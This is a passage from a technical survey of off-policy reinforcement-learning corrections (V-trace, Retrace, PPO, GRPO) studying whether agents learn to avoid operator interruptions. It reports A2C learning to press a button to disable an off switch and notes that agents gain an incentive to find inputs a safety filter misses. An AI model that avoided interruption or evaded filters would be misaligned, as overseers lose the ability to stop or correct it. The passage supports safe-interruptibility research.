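|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
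| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Off-policy Q($\lambda$) was the best of the four at $\lambda = 0.5$, far above the theoretical limit of 0.005 for a discount of 0.99, the usual choice for Atari agents. The limit is evidently very cautious, but the algorithm does collapse when $\lambda$ is too high, and a designer can't tell in advance where that starts.

Retrace's lead over tree backup is less certain. At $\lambda = 0$ all the coefficients are 0, so the three algorithms are identical, yet their scores range from 0.43 to 0.55. This range overstates the noise at other settings, because the rescaling exaggerates small differences when all the algorithms do about equally well. Still, a lead of 0.05 at $\lambda = 1$ is weak evidence that Retrace is better.

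### V-trace

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, needed a correction for a different kind of agent. IMPALA runs many copies of the environment on separate machines, called actors, which send their recorded runs to a central learner. By the time the learner uses a run, its policy may be several updates ahead of the one that produced the data. The learner also estimates state values $V(s)$ instead of action values, as many actor-critic agents do, so it can't use Retrace directly. Its V-trace target is

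$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\,(c_t\cdots c_{t+k-1})\,\rho_{t+k}\,\big[\,r_{t+k} + \gamma V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k})\,\big]$$

$$\rho_t = \min\!\Big(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big), \qquad c_t = \min\!\Big(\bar c,\ \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)$$

The truncation levels $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$ are hyperparameters, with $\bar\rho \ge \bar c$. If the behavior and target policies are the same and $\bar c \ge 1$, every truncated ratio is 1 and the target is the ordinary $n$-step return.

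Unlike Retrace, V-trace must weight the errors themselves, because a state value doesn't specify the first action as an action value does. The value of $s_2$ depends on how often the robot takes $a$ or $b$ there, so the error in brackets averages zero at the target policy's values only if the weights restore the target policy's proportions of $a$ and $b$.

Truncating the weight changes those proportions. In the data, action $a$ appears with probability $\mu(a\mid s)$ and gets the weight $\min(\bar\rho, \pi/\mu)$, so its total influence is $\min(\bar\rho\,\mu(a\mid s), \pi(a\mid s))$. Rescaled to add up to 1, these influences define a policy:

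$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a\mid s) = \frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a\mid s),\,\pi(a\mid s)\big)}{\sum_x \min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(x\mid s),\,\pi(x\mid s)\big)}$$

Espeholt and colleagues prove that V-trace converges to the values of the policy $\pi_{\bar\rho}$ when values are stored in a table. Without truncation, $\pi_{\bar\rho}$ is the target policy, and it approaches the behaviour policy as $\bar\rho$ approaches 0. The other truncation level, $\bar c$, affects only the speed of learning and the variance.

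They tried $\bar\rho$ at 1, 10 and 100 and found that 1 worked best. They also compared four versions of the agent on five tasks in a 3D environment, using the three best of 24 hyperparameter settings for each. On a task of finding goals in a maze, the final score was 94.9 without any correction and 229.2 with V-trace. When they drew half of each training batch from a replay buffer, which made the data older, the uncorrected agent got worse on all five tasks and V-trace improved on all five.

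A third version corrected only the policy update, not the value targets. Without replay, it did about as well as V-trace and beat it on two tasks, so at small lags most of the benefit seems to come from weighting the policy update. With replay, V-trace did better on four of the five tasks. Uncorrected returns look worse here than in value-based agents such as Rainbow. The agents differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that an actor-critic agent uses the recorded actions twice, once to estimate values and once to decide which actions to make more likely.

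### V-trace with an operator in $s_2$

Suppose that the log contains the true probabilities of the executed policy, that $\theta = 0.5$, and that both truncation levels are 1. The influence of $a$ in $s_2$ is $\min(0.45, 0.9) = 0.45$ and that of $b$ is $\min(0.55, 0.1) = 0.1$. V-trace therefore evaluates a policy that picks $b$ with probability

$$w = \frac{0.1}{0.45 + 0.1} \approx 0.18$$

This lies between the intended policy's 0.1 and the executed policy's 0.55. If the agent always takes $a$ in $s_1$, the route through $s_2$ is worth 1.88 under V-trace, compared with 1.93 under the intended policy and 1.63 under the executed one. Staying in $s_1$ is worth 1.8, so the robot keeps using the route. A truncation level of 2 would recover the intended policy exactly, since the largest ratio is 2. In general, exact recovery requires $\bar\rho$ to be at least $1/(1-\theta)$.

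How much of the override gets through depends on the agent's own exploration. If the intended policy picks $b$ with probability $p$, then

$$w = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-\theta)}$$

If $p = 0$, then $w = 0$ however often the operator intervenes, because V-trace gives no weight to an action the agent would never choose. With $p = 0.1$, the agent gives up the route once $\theta$ exceeds about 0.74, and at $\theta = 0.99$ the learned value corresponds to interruption on 92% of visits. Actor-critic agents often get a bonus for randomness, which Espeholt and colleagues recommend to prevent premature convergence. This bonus keeps $p$ above zero, so the learned value still depends somewhat on how often the operator intervenes.

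Reducing exploration over time doesn't automatically solve this. Under the schedule where the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ and the escape probability $1-\theta$ both shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, $p$ is half of $\varepsilon$ and $w$ approaches one third. The route is then worth 1.78, and the robot stays in $s_1$. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $1-\theta$, for example like $n^{-0.6}$ and $n^{-0.4}$ respectively, $w$ goes to zero. The product of $\varepsilon$ and $1-\theta$ still shrinks like $1/n$, which Orseau and Armstrong's exploration condition allows.

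V-trace treats data from an earlier version of the agent the same way as data from an operator. If the 55% share of $b$ came from the robot's own past exploration, the learned value would be the same 1.88 until those data left the buffer. A change in the other direction causes more trouble. If the data come from a policy that picked $b$ 10% of the time, and the robot's exploration rate then rises until it picks $b$ 45% of the time, the ratio for $b$ is 4.5. V-trace truncates it to 1, and $w$ is only 0.15. The robot values the route at 1.90 when it is worth 1.7, so it keeps visiting $s_2$ until enough new data arrive. Retrace and tree backup use the current policy's probabilities in $\delta$, without truncation, and would aim for the right value immediately.

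### When the log misses the override

All these figures for V-trace assume that the program has the probability of each action under the executed policy. The agent's software normally has only the probability under the agent's own policy, which is what Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton's implementation stores in its buffer. If an operator forces $b$ and the program logs it with the agent's probability of 0.1, the computed ratio is $0.1/0.1 = 1$. The ratio for $a$ is also 1, so the data look on-policy.

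V-trace then makes no correction. Its proof still applies if the logged probability replaces $\mu$ in the weight and the true $\mu$ determines how often each action occurs. The influence of each action becomes $\mu(a\mid s)\times 1$, so V-trace learns the values of the executed policy. The interruption weight is 0.55, the route's estimated value is 1.63, and the robot avoids its operator. V-trace has become an on-policy algorithm, although its code is unchanged. Reweighting the whole return fails in the same way.

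The policy update also suffers in $s_1$, one step earlier, where the lower value of $s_2$ makes staying look better. In $s_2$ itself, the agent keeps learning to prefer $a$, because the forced actions still earn less than the chosen ones.

Retrace, by contrast, keeps the same fixed point. Its errors still average zero at the intended policy's values, because $\delta$ depends on the recorded action and not on its logged probability. But every coefficient is now $\lambda$, which turns Retrace into off-policy Q($\lambda$). In $s_2$ with $\lambda = 1$, the coefficient for $b$ is 1, but the condition allows at most 0.18, so convergence is no longer guaranteed.

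In the two-state world this does no harm. Both actions in $s_2$ lead back to $s_1$, and the errors disappear after two rounds of average updates. A different layout shows the risk. Suppose the robot stands at a door, where it can leave, which ends the task, or wait, which keeps it at the door. It intends to leave 90% of the time, the operator makes it wait on 60% of occasions, and the discount is 0.9. The executed policy waits with probability 0.64. With the wrong probabilities and $\lambda = 1$, one full round of updates multiplies the error in the entry for waiting by

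$$-\frac{0.9\times(0.64-0.1)}{1-0.9\times 0.64} \approx -1.15$$

The error changes sign and grows by 15% each round (own calculation). With the correct probabilities, a single round removes it. At an override rate of 50%, each round multiplies the error by −0.80, so it shrinks even with the wrong log. A small learning rate would also damp the oscillation in this example. A program that computes its targets from a rarely updated copy of the network comes closer to full rounds and would be more exposed to the growing error.

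Tree backup never uses the behaviour policy's probabilities, so errors in them can't affect it. Its coefficient satisfies the convergence condition whatever the operator does.

| Method ($\lambda = 1$, truncation 1) | $w$ with the executed policy's probabilities | $w$ with the agent's own probabilities | Effect of the wrong log on convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully reweighted return | 0.1 | 0.55 | Converges to the wrong value |
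| V-trace | 0.18 | 0.55 | Converges to the wrong value |
| Retrace | 0.1 | 0.1 | Guarantee lost |
| Tree backup | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |

These corrections don't help if the program logs the intended action instead of the executed one. Retrace and tree backup then both end up with $w = 0.55$, as one-step methods do.

There are two ways to correct the probabilities. Munos and colleagues suggest estimating an unknown behaviour policy from the data, which here means counting how often each action occurs in $s_2$. This is easy with a table but much harder with a neural network and an operator whose habits change. Alternatively, if the program knows which steps the operator forced, it can set $\rho$ and $c$ to 0 on those steps, so that the return stops there and uses the current estimate. V-trace then learns only from the unforced visits, in which $a$ and $b$ occur in a ratio of nine to one, and $w$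 is 0.1. This result is better than the one V-trace gets with the exact probabilities, and it doesn't require knowing $\theta$.

The shortcut assumes that the operator's decision doesn't depend on what the agent was about to do. A safety filter that replaces half of the robot's choices of $a$ and none of its choices of $b$ leaves 45 unforced visits with $a$ for every 10 with $b$, which brings $w$ back to 0.18. Retrace's convergence condition still holds with the shortcut, because the share of visits in which the agent chose an action and carried it out can't exceed the probability with which it chose that action.

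Like Expected SARSA, tree backup and Retrace ignore a worn gripper's slips unless the designer includes them in the target policy.

### Speed, variance and bias

*Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* explains why no correction is best in every respect. It splits the error left after an update into three parts: random variation in the data (variance), the old error that the update fails to remove, and the distance between the algorithm's fixed point and the intended values (bias). Retrace, for example, keeps variance and bias low but removes the old error more slowly, while uncorrected returns have higher bias.

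The paper proves that the three can't all be small at once. The proof compares two environments that differ only in the rewards in some part that the data rarely reach. An algorithm with limited data usually can't tell them apart, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. An operator who nearly always forces $b$ in $s_2$ creates such a part, since the data then contain almost no information about what $a$ would earn, and no choice of coefficients can supply it.

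The paper's own method, α-Retrace, trades some bias for speed. It applies Retrace to a mixture of the target policy, with weight $\alpha$, and the behaviour policy, with weight $1-\alpha$. The closer the mixture is to the behaviour policy, the fewer returns it cuts. With the same operator and $\theta = 0.5$, the interruption weight is

$$w = 0.1\,\alpha + 0.55\,(1-\alpha)$$

and the robot gives up the route when $\alpha$ falls below about 0.56. The same mixing doesn't work for tree backup. It moves the fixed point without making learning much faster, because tree backup shortens returns even when the two policies coincide.

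How much bias is worth accepting depends on the amount of data. In a small test environment with a uniformly random behaviour policy, values of $\alpha$ near 0 gave the most accurate estimates early on, and the best value rose towards 1 as data accumulated. The paper proves that, if each state has a single best action, some $\alpha$ below 1 leaves the greedy choices unchanged and learns at least as fast as ordinary Retrace. However, the right $\alpha$ depends on the gaps between action values, which the agent doesn't know at the start.

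C-trace, the version for large agents, adjusts $\alpha$ during training to keep learning at a chosen speed. On 57 Atari games, it matched or outperformed both uncorrected returns and Retrace in R2D2, a large agent with memory. In a DQN agent, it learned about as fast as 10-step uncorrected returns and reached better final scores. These results average only two runs per game for R2D2 and three for DQN.

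C-trace's automatic adjustment can make a supervised agent more sensitive to interruptions. If C-trace kept the average coefficient in $s_2$ at 0.7, it could leave $\alpha$ at 1 up to $\theta = 1/3$, and $w$ would stay at 0.1. Beyond that, further interruptions would cut more returns, and C-trace would lower $\alpha$ to compensate. As a result, $w$ would rise to 0.25 at $\theta = 0.5$ and to 0.34 at $\theta = 0.6$, where the robot would abandon the route. C-trace sets one $\alpha$ for all the data, so an operator who intervenes in only a few states would move it less than this. But that $\alpha$ applies everywhere, so heavy supervision in one part of the environment could make the agent more sensitive to interruptions in all the others.

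## PPO: clipped updates on data from the previous policy

V-trace and Retrace use the importance ratio to correct for the difference between the behaviour policy and the target policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses the same ratio to compare the agent's current policy with its policy from a few updates earlier. Researchers class PPO as on-policy because it discards each batch of data after learning from it. But it makes many updates on each batch, and after the first one the data come from a slightly outdated policy. An operator's overrides affect PPO mainly through its estimates of how good each action is, and the ratio doesn't correct those estimates.

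### Policy gradients and advantages

Q-learning and SARSA learn action values and derive a policy from them. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly. A neural network outputs the probability of each action, and training raises the probabilities of actions that turned out better than usual. The advantage measures how much better:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average value of the state under the current policy, so the advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, sum to zero.

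Suppose that the robot in the two-state world takes $a$ in $s_1$ half the time and always chooses $a$ in $s_2$. Without interruptions, $s_1$ is worth 1.92. Taking $a$ there is worth 1.98 and taking $b$ is worth 1.86, so the advantage of $a$ is +0.06 and that of $b$ is −0.06. (These and all later figures for this world are own calculations.)

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the return fastest. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, give the usual estimate of it:

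$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\nabla \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

The program averages over the recorded steps, and each step pushes the probability of its action up if the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ is positive and down if it is negative. The resulting gradient estimate is valid only for data from the current policy, so in principle the program should collect a new batch after every update. Schulman and colleagues write that repeated updates on the same batch with this formula often change the policy so much that they ruin it.

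*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, an earlier method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In theory, TRPO guarantees that every update improves the policy, although the practical version relies on several approximations. PPO aims for a similar effect with simpler computations.

### One round of PPO

PPO repeats the same round throughout training. First, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps with its current policy, and the program records the states, actions, rewards and action probabilities. Then the program estimates the advantage of each recorded action with the help of a second network, which estimates $V$:

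$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots,\qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one recorded reward and the value of the next state. With $\lambda$ near 1, it consists mostly of recorded rewards. Schulman and colleagues use 0.95.

Next, the program splits the batch into small groups and updates the network on each of them, going through the whole batch several times. Each update increases the clipped objective:

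$$L = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The clip function limits the ratio to the range $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$. If the advantage is positive, raising the action's probability increases the objective only until the ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only until the ratio reaches $1-\epsilon$. PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the limit applies only to changes that improve the objective. When the policy has moved in the wrong direction on a sample, that sample keeps its full effect on the gradient and pushes the policy back.

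At the start of a round, the policy being updated is the same as the one that collected the data, so every probability ratio is 1 and the first update is an ordinary policy-gradient update. Each update changes the policy, so later updates use data from an older version of it. For simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues collect 2,048 steps and go through them ten times in minibatches of 64, for a total of 320 updates per batch. For Atari games, they make only three passes over 1,024 steps in minibatches of 256, for a total of 12 updates.

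### The same push in the other direction

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and uninterrupted updates, the positive advantage of $a$ in $s_1$ pushes $\pi(a\mid s_1)$ up from 0.5. At 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 for $a$ and 0.8 for $b$, so raising $\pi(a\mid s_1)$ further doesn't increase either action's term in the clipped objective.

Now let the operator force $b$ on half the visits to $s_2$. The value of $s_1$ falls to 1.72, and taking $a$ there is worth 1.68, against 1.76 for $b$. The advantage of $a$ is now −0.04, and the update pushes its probability towards 0.4. In general the advantage is

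$$A(s_1,a) = 0.06 - 0.2\,\theta$$

which changes sign at $\theta = 0.3$, where SARSA also gives up the route. The clip range limits how far the policy moves in one round but has no effect on the direction. If every round went exactly to the limit, the probability of $a$ would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.28, 0.14 and then 0, so the robot would abandon the route after four batches. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ it would take eight.

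Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help either. With $\lambda = 0$, the interruptions affect the advantage estimate through $V(s_2)$, which the second network learns from the recorded returns. With a higher $\lambda$, the lost rewards enter the estimate directly, which leaves its average unchanged but makes single estimates noisier. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a trip through $s_2$ has an estimated advantage of about +0.20 if the operator leaves the robot alone and −0.28 if the operator interrupts it. A batch of 2,048 steps contains about 680 such trips, enough to average out most of the noise. With $\theta = 0.35$, however, the average advantage is only −0.01, about the size of the remaining error, so a single batch could shift the robot's policy in either direction.

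If a worn gripper turns $a$ into $b$ on 60% of visits, the advantage is −0.06, and PPO correctly learns to stay in $s_1$. Like SARSA, PPO responds the same way to damage and to an operator.

### What the ratio leaves uncorrected

The ratio adjusts only for the new policy's probability of the action at one step. The actions that followed it, the states in the batch and the advantages all come from the old policy. In the example without interruptions, once the first updates have raised $\pi(a\mid s_1)$ to 0.6, the advantage of $a$ is about 0.046, but the remaining passes still use 0.06. The robot would also now spend 37.5% of its time in $s_2$, compared with a third in the batch.

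The effect on the predicted improvement is small if the policy changes little. The unclipped objective, computed on the old batch, predicts that raising the probability to 0.6 adds 0.0192 to the return from $s_1$. The real gain is 0.0185, so the error is about 4%. If the probability went straight to 1, the predicted gain would be 0.096 and the real one 0.08, an error of 20%.

Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, give the inequality that justifies staying close to the old policy:

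$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ \ge\ \mathbb E\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\Big] - \frac{2\gamma\, C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb E\big[D(\pi_{\text{new}},\pi_{\text{old}})\big]$$

$J$ is a policy's expected return, and $D$ measures the difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities. $C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage over the old one. The unclipped objective estimates the first term, and the second term is a penalty for using data from the old policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $C$ is 19,800, so the guarantee covers only tiny policy changes. PPO replaces the penalty with a clip range, which is a rule of thumb.

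Montenegro and colleagues place on-policy and off-policy methods on a spectrum and say that several updates on a fixed batch introduce a mild mismatch between the data and the policy being updated. PPO discards its data after each round, so it reacts quickly to a change in supervision. If the interruptions stop, the next batch of 2,048 steps reflects the change, whereas a DQN buffer may keep old steps for a million more.

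### How well clipping keeps the policies close

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, rescaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.70 with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Without clipping it was −0.39, because the agent did far worse than a random policy on one task. A version that penalised the distance between the two policies instead of clipping scored at most 0.74.

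Clipping does not stop the ratio from leaving its range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that the first update is the same with and without clipping, so its size depends on the learning rate and the shape of the objective. If one large update took $\pi(a\mid s_1)$ from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio for $a$ would be 1.4. The steps with a positive advantage for $a$ would then stop contributing to the gradient, but they wouldn't pull the probability back to 0.6.

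In their measurements on a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded $1+\epsilon$, but the average distance between successive policies stayed within the limit they used for TRPO. PPO therefore keeps its policies close on average, but not in every state. A state with frequent interruptions could be an exception that an average over the whole batch wouldn't reveal.

Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping on three tasks, with at least 80 agents for each estimate. After they tuned the learning rate and other code details, it scored 2,371 on a hopping robot, against 2,513 for standard PPO, and 831 against 806 on the humanoid. It did worse on a two-legged walker, with 2,867 against 3,292. The −0.39 in the original paper, which seems inconsistent with these results, came from a comparison that used one fixed learning rate. For the walker, the tuned version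 without clipping used a learning rate less than a fifth of standard PPO's. Small updates can apparently provide much of the benefit of clipping. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring the distance between the old and new policies during training, since the policy can change destructively even with clipping.

An update that stays close to the previous policy can still make it worse. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared PPO's objective with the true reward around the current policy. Early in training the two roughly agreed. Later, updates that raised the objective often lowered the true reward, and for PPO this happened consistently even when the researchers estimated the objective from far more data than usual. With the usual 2,000 or so steps of data, the estimated gradient correlated poorly with the true one,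 and sometimes not at all. In a walking task, the value network fitted its training targets well, but its predictions were about 50% off the true values.

An error of that size would obscure an advantage of −0.04 if it varied from state to state. A deep PPO agent might therefore respond to rare interruptions less reliably than the two-state calculation suggests. The agents in both papers had no operator, so neither paper shows whether this noise prevents an agent from learning about interruptions or only delays that learning.

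### More passes and older batches

Since each batch is hard to collect, PPO users may want to make more passes over it or keep it for longer. Montenegro and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots, with ten runs per setting. In one version, PPO made four or eight times as many passes over each new batch. In the other, it trained on the newest batch together with those from the previous three or seven rounds, comparing each old action's current probability with its probability when the agent took it. Both versions made the same number of updates. The table gives average final scores, where higher is better.

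| Version | Reacher | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | −4.35 | 2,430 | 2,530 | 4,330 |
| 4 times as many passes | −6.76 | 682 | 1,190 | 4,840 |
| 8 times as many passes | −7.97 | 392 | 415 | 3,940 |
| Data from 4 rounds | −4.25 | 3,740 | 3,220 | 5,960 |
| Data from 8 rounds | −4.15 | 3,650 | 2,130 | 5,870 |

Extra passes over one batch badly hurt performance on three of the four tasks. The same number of updates on data from four rounds improved the score on all four, though the gain on Reacher was within the uncertainty. With data from eight rounds, the score on Hopper fell below that of standard PPO. Montenegro and colleagues suggest several causes, including that the agent made 2,560 updates per round instead of 320 and that each minibatch of 64 steps contained only eight new ones. When they used larger minibatches and made the same number of updates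 as standard PPO, older data still helped, and most of the gain came from the first four rounds.

The reused advantages are also stale because the program doesn't recompute them with the newer value network. Montenegro and colleagues derive a version of the inequality with an extra penalty for this. This penalty depends on how much the policies in the window differ from each other, and no update to the current policy can reduce it. Other variants of PPO use extra computation to recompute the advantages of old steps, for example with V-trace.

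When an operator overrides some of the agent's actions, the window keeps those overrides in the update after they stop. Suppose the operator has been forcing $b$ on half the visits to $s_2$ and then stops. The advantage of $a$ in $s_1$ is −0.04 in old batches and +0.06 in new ones. Standard PPO starts to favor $a$ with the first new batch. With four rounds in the window, the average advantage is still −0.015 after one new batch and turns positive after two. With eight rounds, it turns positive after four new batches. These figures hold the policy at 0.5 and ignore clipping, which removes more of the older steps.

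Clipping can also discard too much when the data are very old. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports this for GRPO, a method for training language models that also clips the ratio. With very old samples, the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 removed most of the useful signal. Widening it to 0 to 5 restored fast early learning, but the run later collapsed.

### A2C and the off switch

The closest test of an on-policy deep agent under interruption is the off-switch experiment by Leike and colleagues, in which A2C learned to press the button and one-step Rainbow did not. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO that makes ordinary policy-gradient updates without a clipped ratio. Leike and colleagues trained it for a million steps, updating it after every five.

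A2C takes the detour over the button because an interruption would lose it more reward. An interrupted agent misses the 50 points for the goal and loses another point on every remaining step of a run that can last 100 steps, while the detour takes only a few steps. Leike and colleagues measure safety with a hidden score that counts only the runs without an interruption, and the detour lowers A2C's score by just 4 points. A reader who looked only at the plots could miss the difference between the two agents.

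A2C's policy sometimes lost its randomness too early, which was one reason Leike and colleagues left out their worst runs. They did not test A2C in the whisky world, because the whisky raises the $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration rate and A2C instead explores through the randomness of its own policy.

PPO would probably press the button too, because its first update on each batch is the same kind as A2C's, its advantages include the lost reward, and the clip range only slows the change. This prediction is uncertain because neither Leike and colleagues nor Langlois and Everitt ran PPO in the off-switch world, and because REINFORCE, an on-policy method, did not simply maximise reward under an override in Langlois and Everitt's one-step experiment.

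### Which probability enters the ratio

When a step is overridden, the program has to decide which action to record and whose probability to store with it. The table uses the V-trace example, in which the robot intends $b$ on 10% of visits to $s_2$ but carries it out on 55%. It shows the ratios at the start of a round and how strongly the objective pushes the policy towards $a$ in $s_2$, where 1 is the strength without interruptions.

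| What the program records | Ratio for $a$ | Ratio for $b$ | Push towards $a$ in $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action, agent's probabilities | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Executed action, agent's probabilities | 1 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Executed action, executed policy's probabilities for old and new | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Executed action, executed policy's for old, agent's for new | 2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Forced steps left out of the policy update | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

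The first and third rows give the correct gradient for the reward the robot actually collects. This gradient is half its usual size because the robot's choice matters on only half the visits.

In the second row, 55% of the actions are $b$, and the program treats them all as choices by a policy that chose $b$ 10% of the time, so the forced steps count far too much. If the robot intended $b$ on only 1% of visits, the push away from $b$ would be about 25 times its normal strength. Clipping limits the error because the forced steps stop contributing once the probability of $b$ has fallen from 0.1 to 0.08. Here the push is at least in the right direction. If the forced action earned more than the robot's own choice, the robot would learn to copy the operator, and the forced steps would again count too much.

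The fourth row contains the true importance ratios for the intended policy, which suit V-trace. Without clipping, they would restore the push of 1 in PPO. But both ratios start outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO treats the steps as if the policy had already moved too far. The objective is flat for both actions, and the robot learns nothing from $s_2$.

None of these choices changes what the robot learns in $s_1$, because the value network still learns a $V(s_2)$ that includes the interruptions. The advantage of $a$ in $s_1$ is therefore −0.05 in every row. A designer who wants PPO to ignore the operator has to change the advantages. The V-trace shortcut, which ends the return at each forced step and learns $V(s_2)$ only from the unforced visits, also works here under the same assumption about the operator. If the robot always intends $a$ in $s_2$, the advantage of $a$ in $s_1$ is then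 +0.06 again for any $\theta$ below 1.

### Action masks and safety filters

Some programs prevent forbidden actions by building the restriction into the policy. An action mask sets the network's score for a forbidden action so low that its probability is practically zero, and the other probabilities increase to compensate. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that training with a mask is a valid policy-gradient update and shows that the mask makes the gradient zero for the forbidden action's score.

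The ratio is correct only if the program applies the same mask to the old and new probabilities. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), which uses PPO to allocate items fairly, explains that unmasked probabilities would describe a different policy from the one that acted. In the earlier example, the policy chooses forward, left and right with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, so masking "right" raises the probability of forward to 62.5%. If an update changes the unmasked probabilities to 40%, 24% and 36%, the masked probability of forward is still 62.5%, so the correct ratio is 1. The unmasked probabilities would give a ratio of 0.8, which is at the edge of the clip range.

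"Valid" here refers to the reward that the agent collects with the mask in place. If a mask ruled out $a$ in $s_2$ on every visit, the advantage of $a$ in $s_1$ would be −0.14, and the robot would learn to avoid the masked state just as it avoids the operator. It would also learn nothing directly about the forbidden action. In the example above, the network's own output still gives going right a probability of 36%, so the agent would go right that often if a designer removed the mask after training.

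A safety filter that replaces an action after the policy has chosen it is closer to an operator. Suppose a filter changes every "right" to "forward", so that the agent goes forward on 70% of steps although its policy gives "forward" a probability of 50%. If the program logs "forward" with 50%, it makes the same mistake as in the second row of the table. Logging the action the policy chose avoids this and makes the filter part of the environment. The mask has an advantage because a program can compute the masked probabilities exactly, while a filter that judges each situation separately may not have any probabilities to store.

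Langlois and Everitt ask how an agent adapts to a wrapper that constrains or guides it. They observe that earlier work by Dalal and colleagues and by Abel and colleagues concentrated on building such wrappers. With correct logging, PPO gets an accurate gradient of the filtered return. Training therefore gives the agent an incentive to avoid states where the filter lowers its reward, and to find inputs that the filter fails to recognise.

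## Language-model training on slightly outdated samples

Developers often train language models with algorithms closely related to PPO. The model writes a response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. In many systems the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the answer. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The result, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, serves as the advantage of every token in the response. GRPO clips the probability ratio as PPO does. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that researchers typically regard GRPO as on-policy in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*.

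Calling language-model training on-policy assumes that the current model wrote the responses. In practice, a separate copy, the sampler, writes them, and its token probabilities can differ from those of the copy being trained, the trainer. The sampler may run different software, or its weights may be a few updates old. Developers can correct for this in several ways, but none changes the reward, so the limits and stops that cut responses short still affect what the model learns.

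### Same weights, different probabilities

In their August 2025 post *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, Yao, Liu and colleagues compared vLLM, a program for fast text generation, with FSDP, a tool for training large models. With identical weights, the two could give significantly different probabilities for the same token. In extreme cases, one gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. *Beyond Precision* (2026) traces the difference to rounding. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Low-precision weights, which speed up generation, increase the difference.

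In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the trainer's probabilities are the intended policy and the sampler's are the executed one. Suppose the model must choose between tokens $a$ and $b$. The trainer gives each a probability of 50%, but the sampler picks $a$ 60% of the time. Both tokens have an advantage of +1, so neither is better. If the samples came from the trainer's own probabilities, the pushes towards $a$ and $b$ would cancel on average. Because the sampler picks $a$ more often, the update instead moves the trainer towards $a$. If both advantages were −1, the update would move it away from $a$.

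Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways to remove this drift. One weights each token by its importance ratio, truncated at 2. The other, score centering, subtracts the sampler's average push at each position. They also split the ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{p_{\text{trainer}}}{p_{\text{sampler}}} = \frac{p_{\text{trainer, current weights}}}{p_{\text{trainer, sampler's weights}}} \times \frac{p_{\text{trainer, sampler's weights}}}{p_{\text{sampler}}}$$

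The first factor measures the lag, and the second measures the numerical difference. In the experiments, the numerical difference stayed roughly constant during training, while the lag grew with the trainer's updates. The table gives the accuracy of a small model on an arithmetic puzzle after 40 training steps. The untrained model scored 8.2%, and training on fresh samples with matching software raised its accuracy to 46.5%.

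| Correction | Low-precision sampler (%) | Sampler that kept its initial weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated ratios | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
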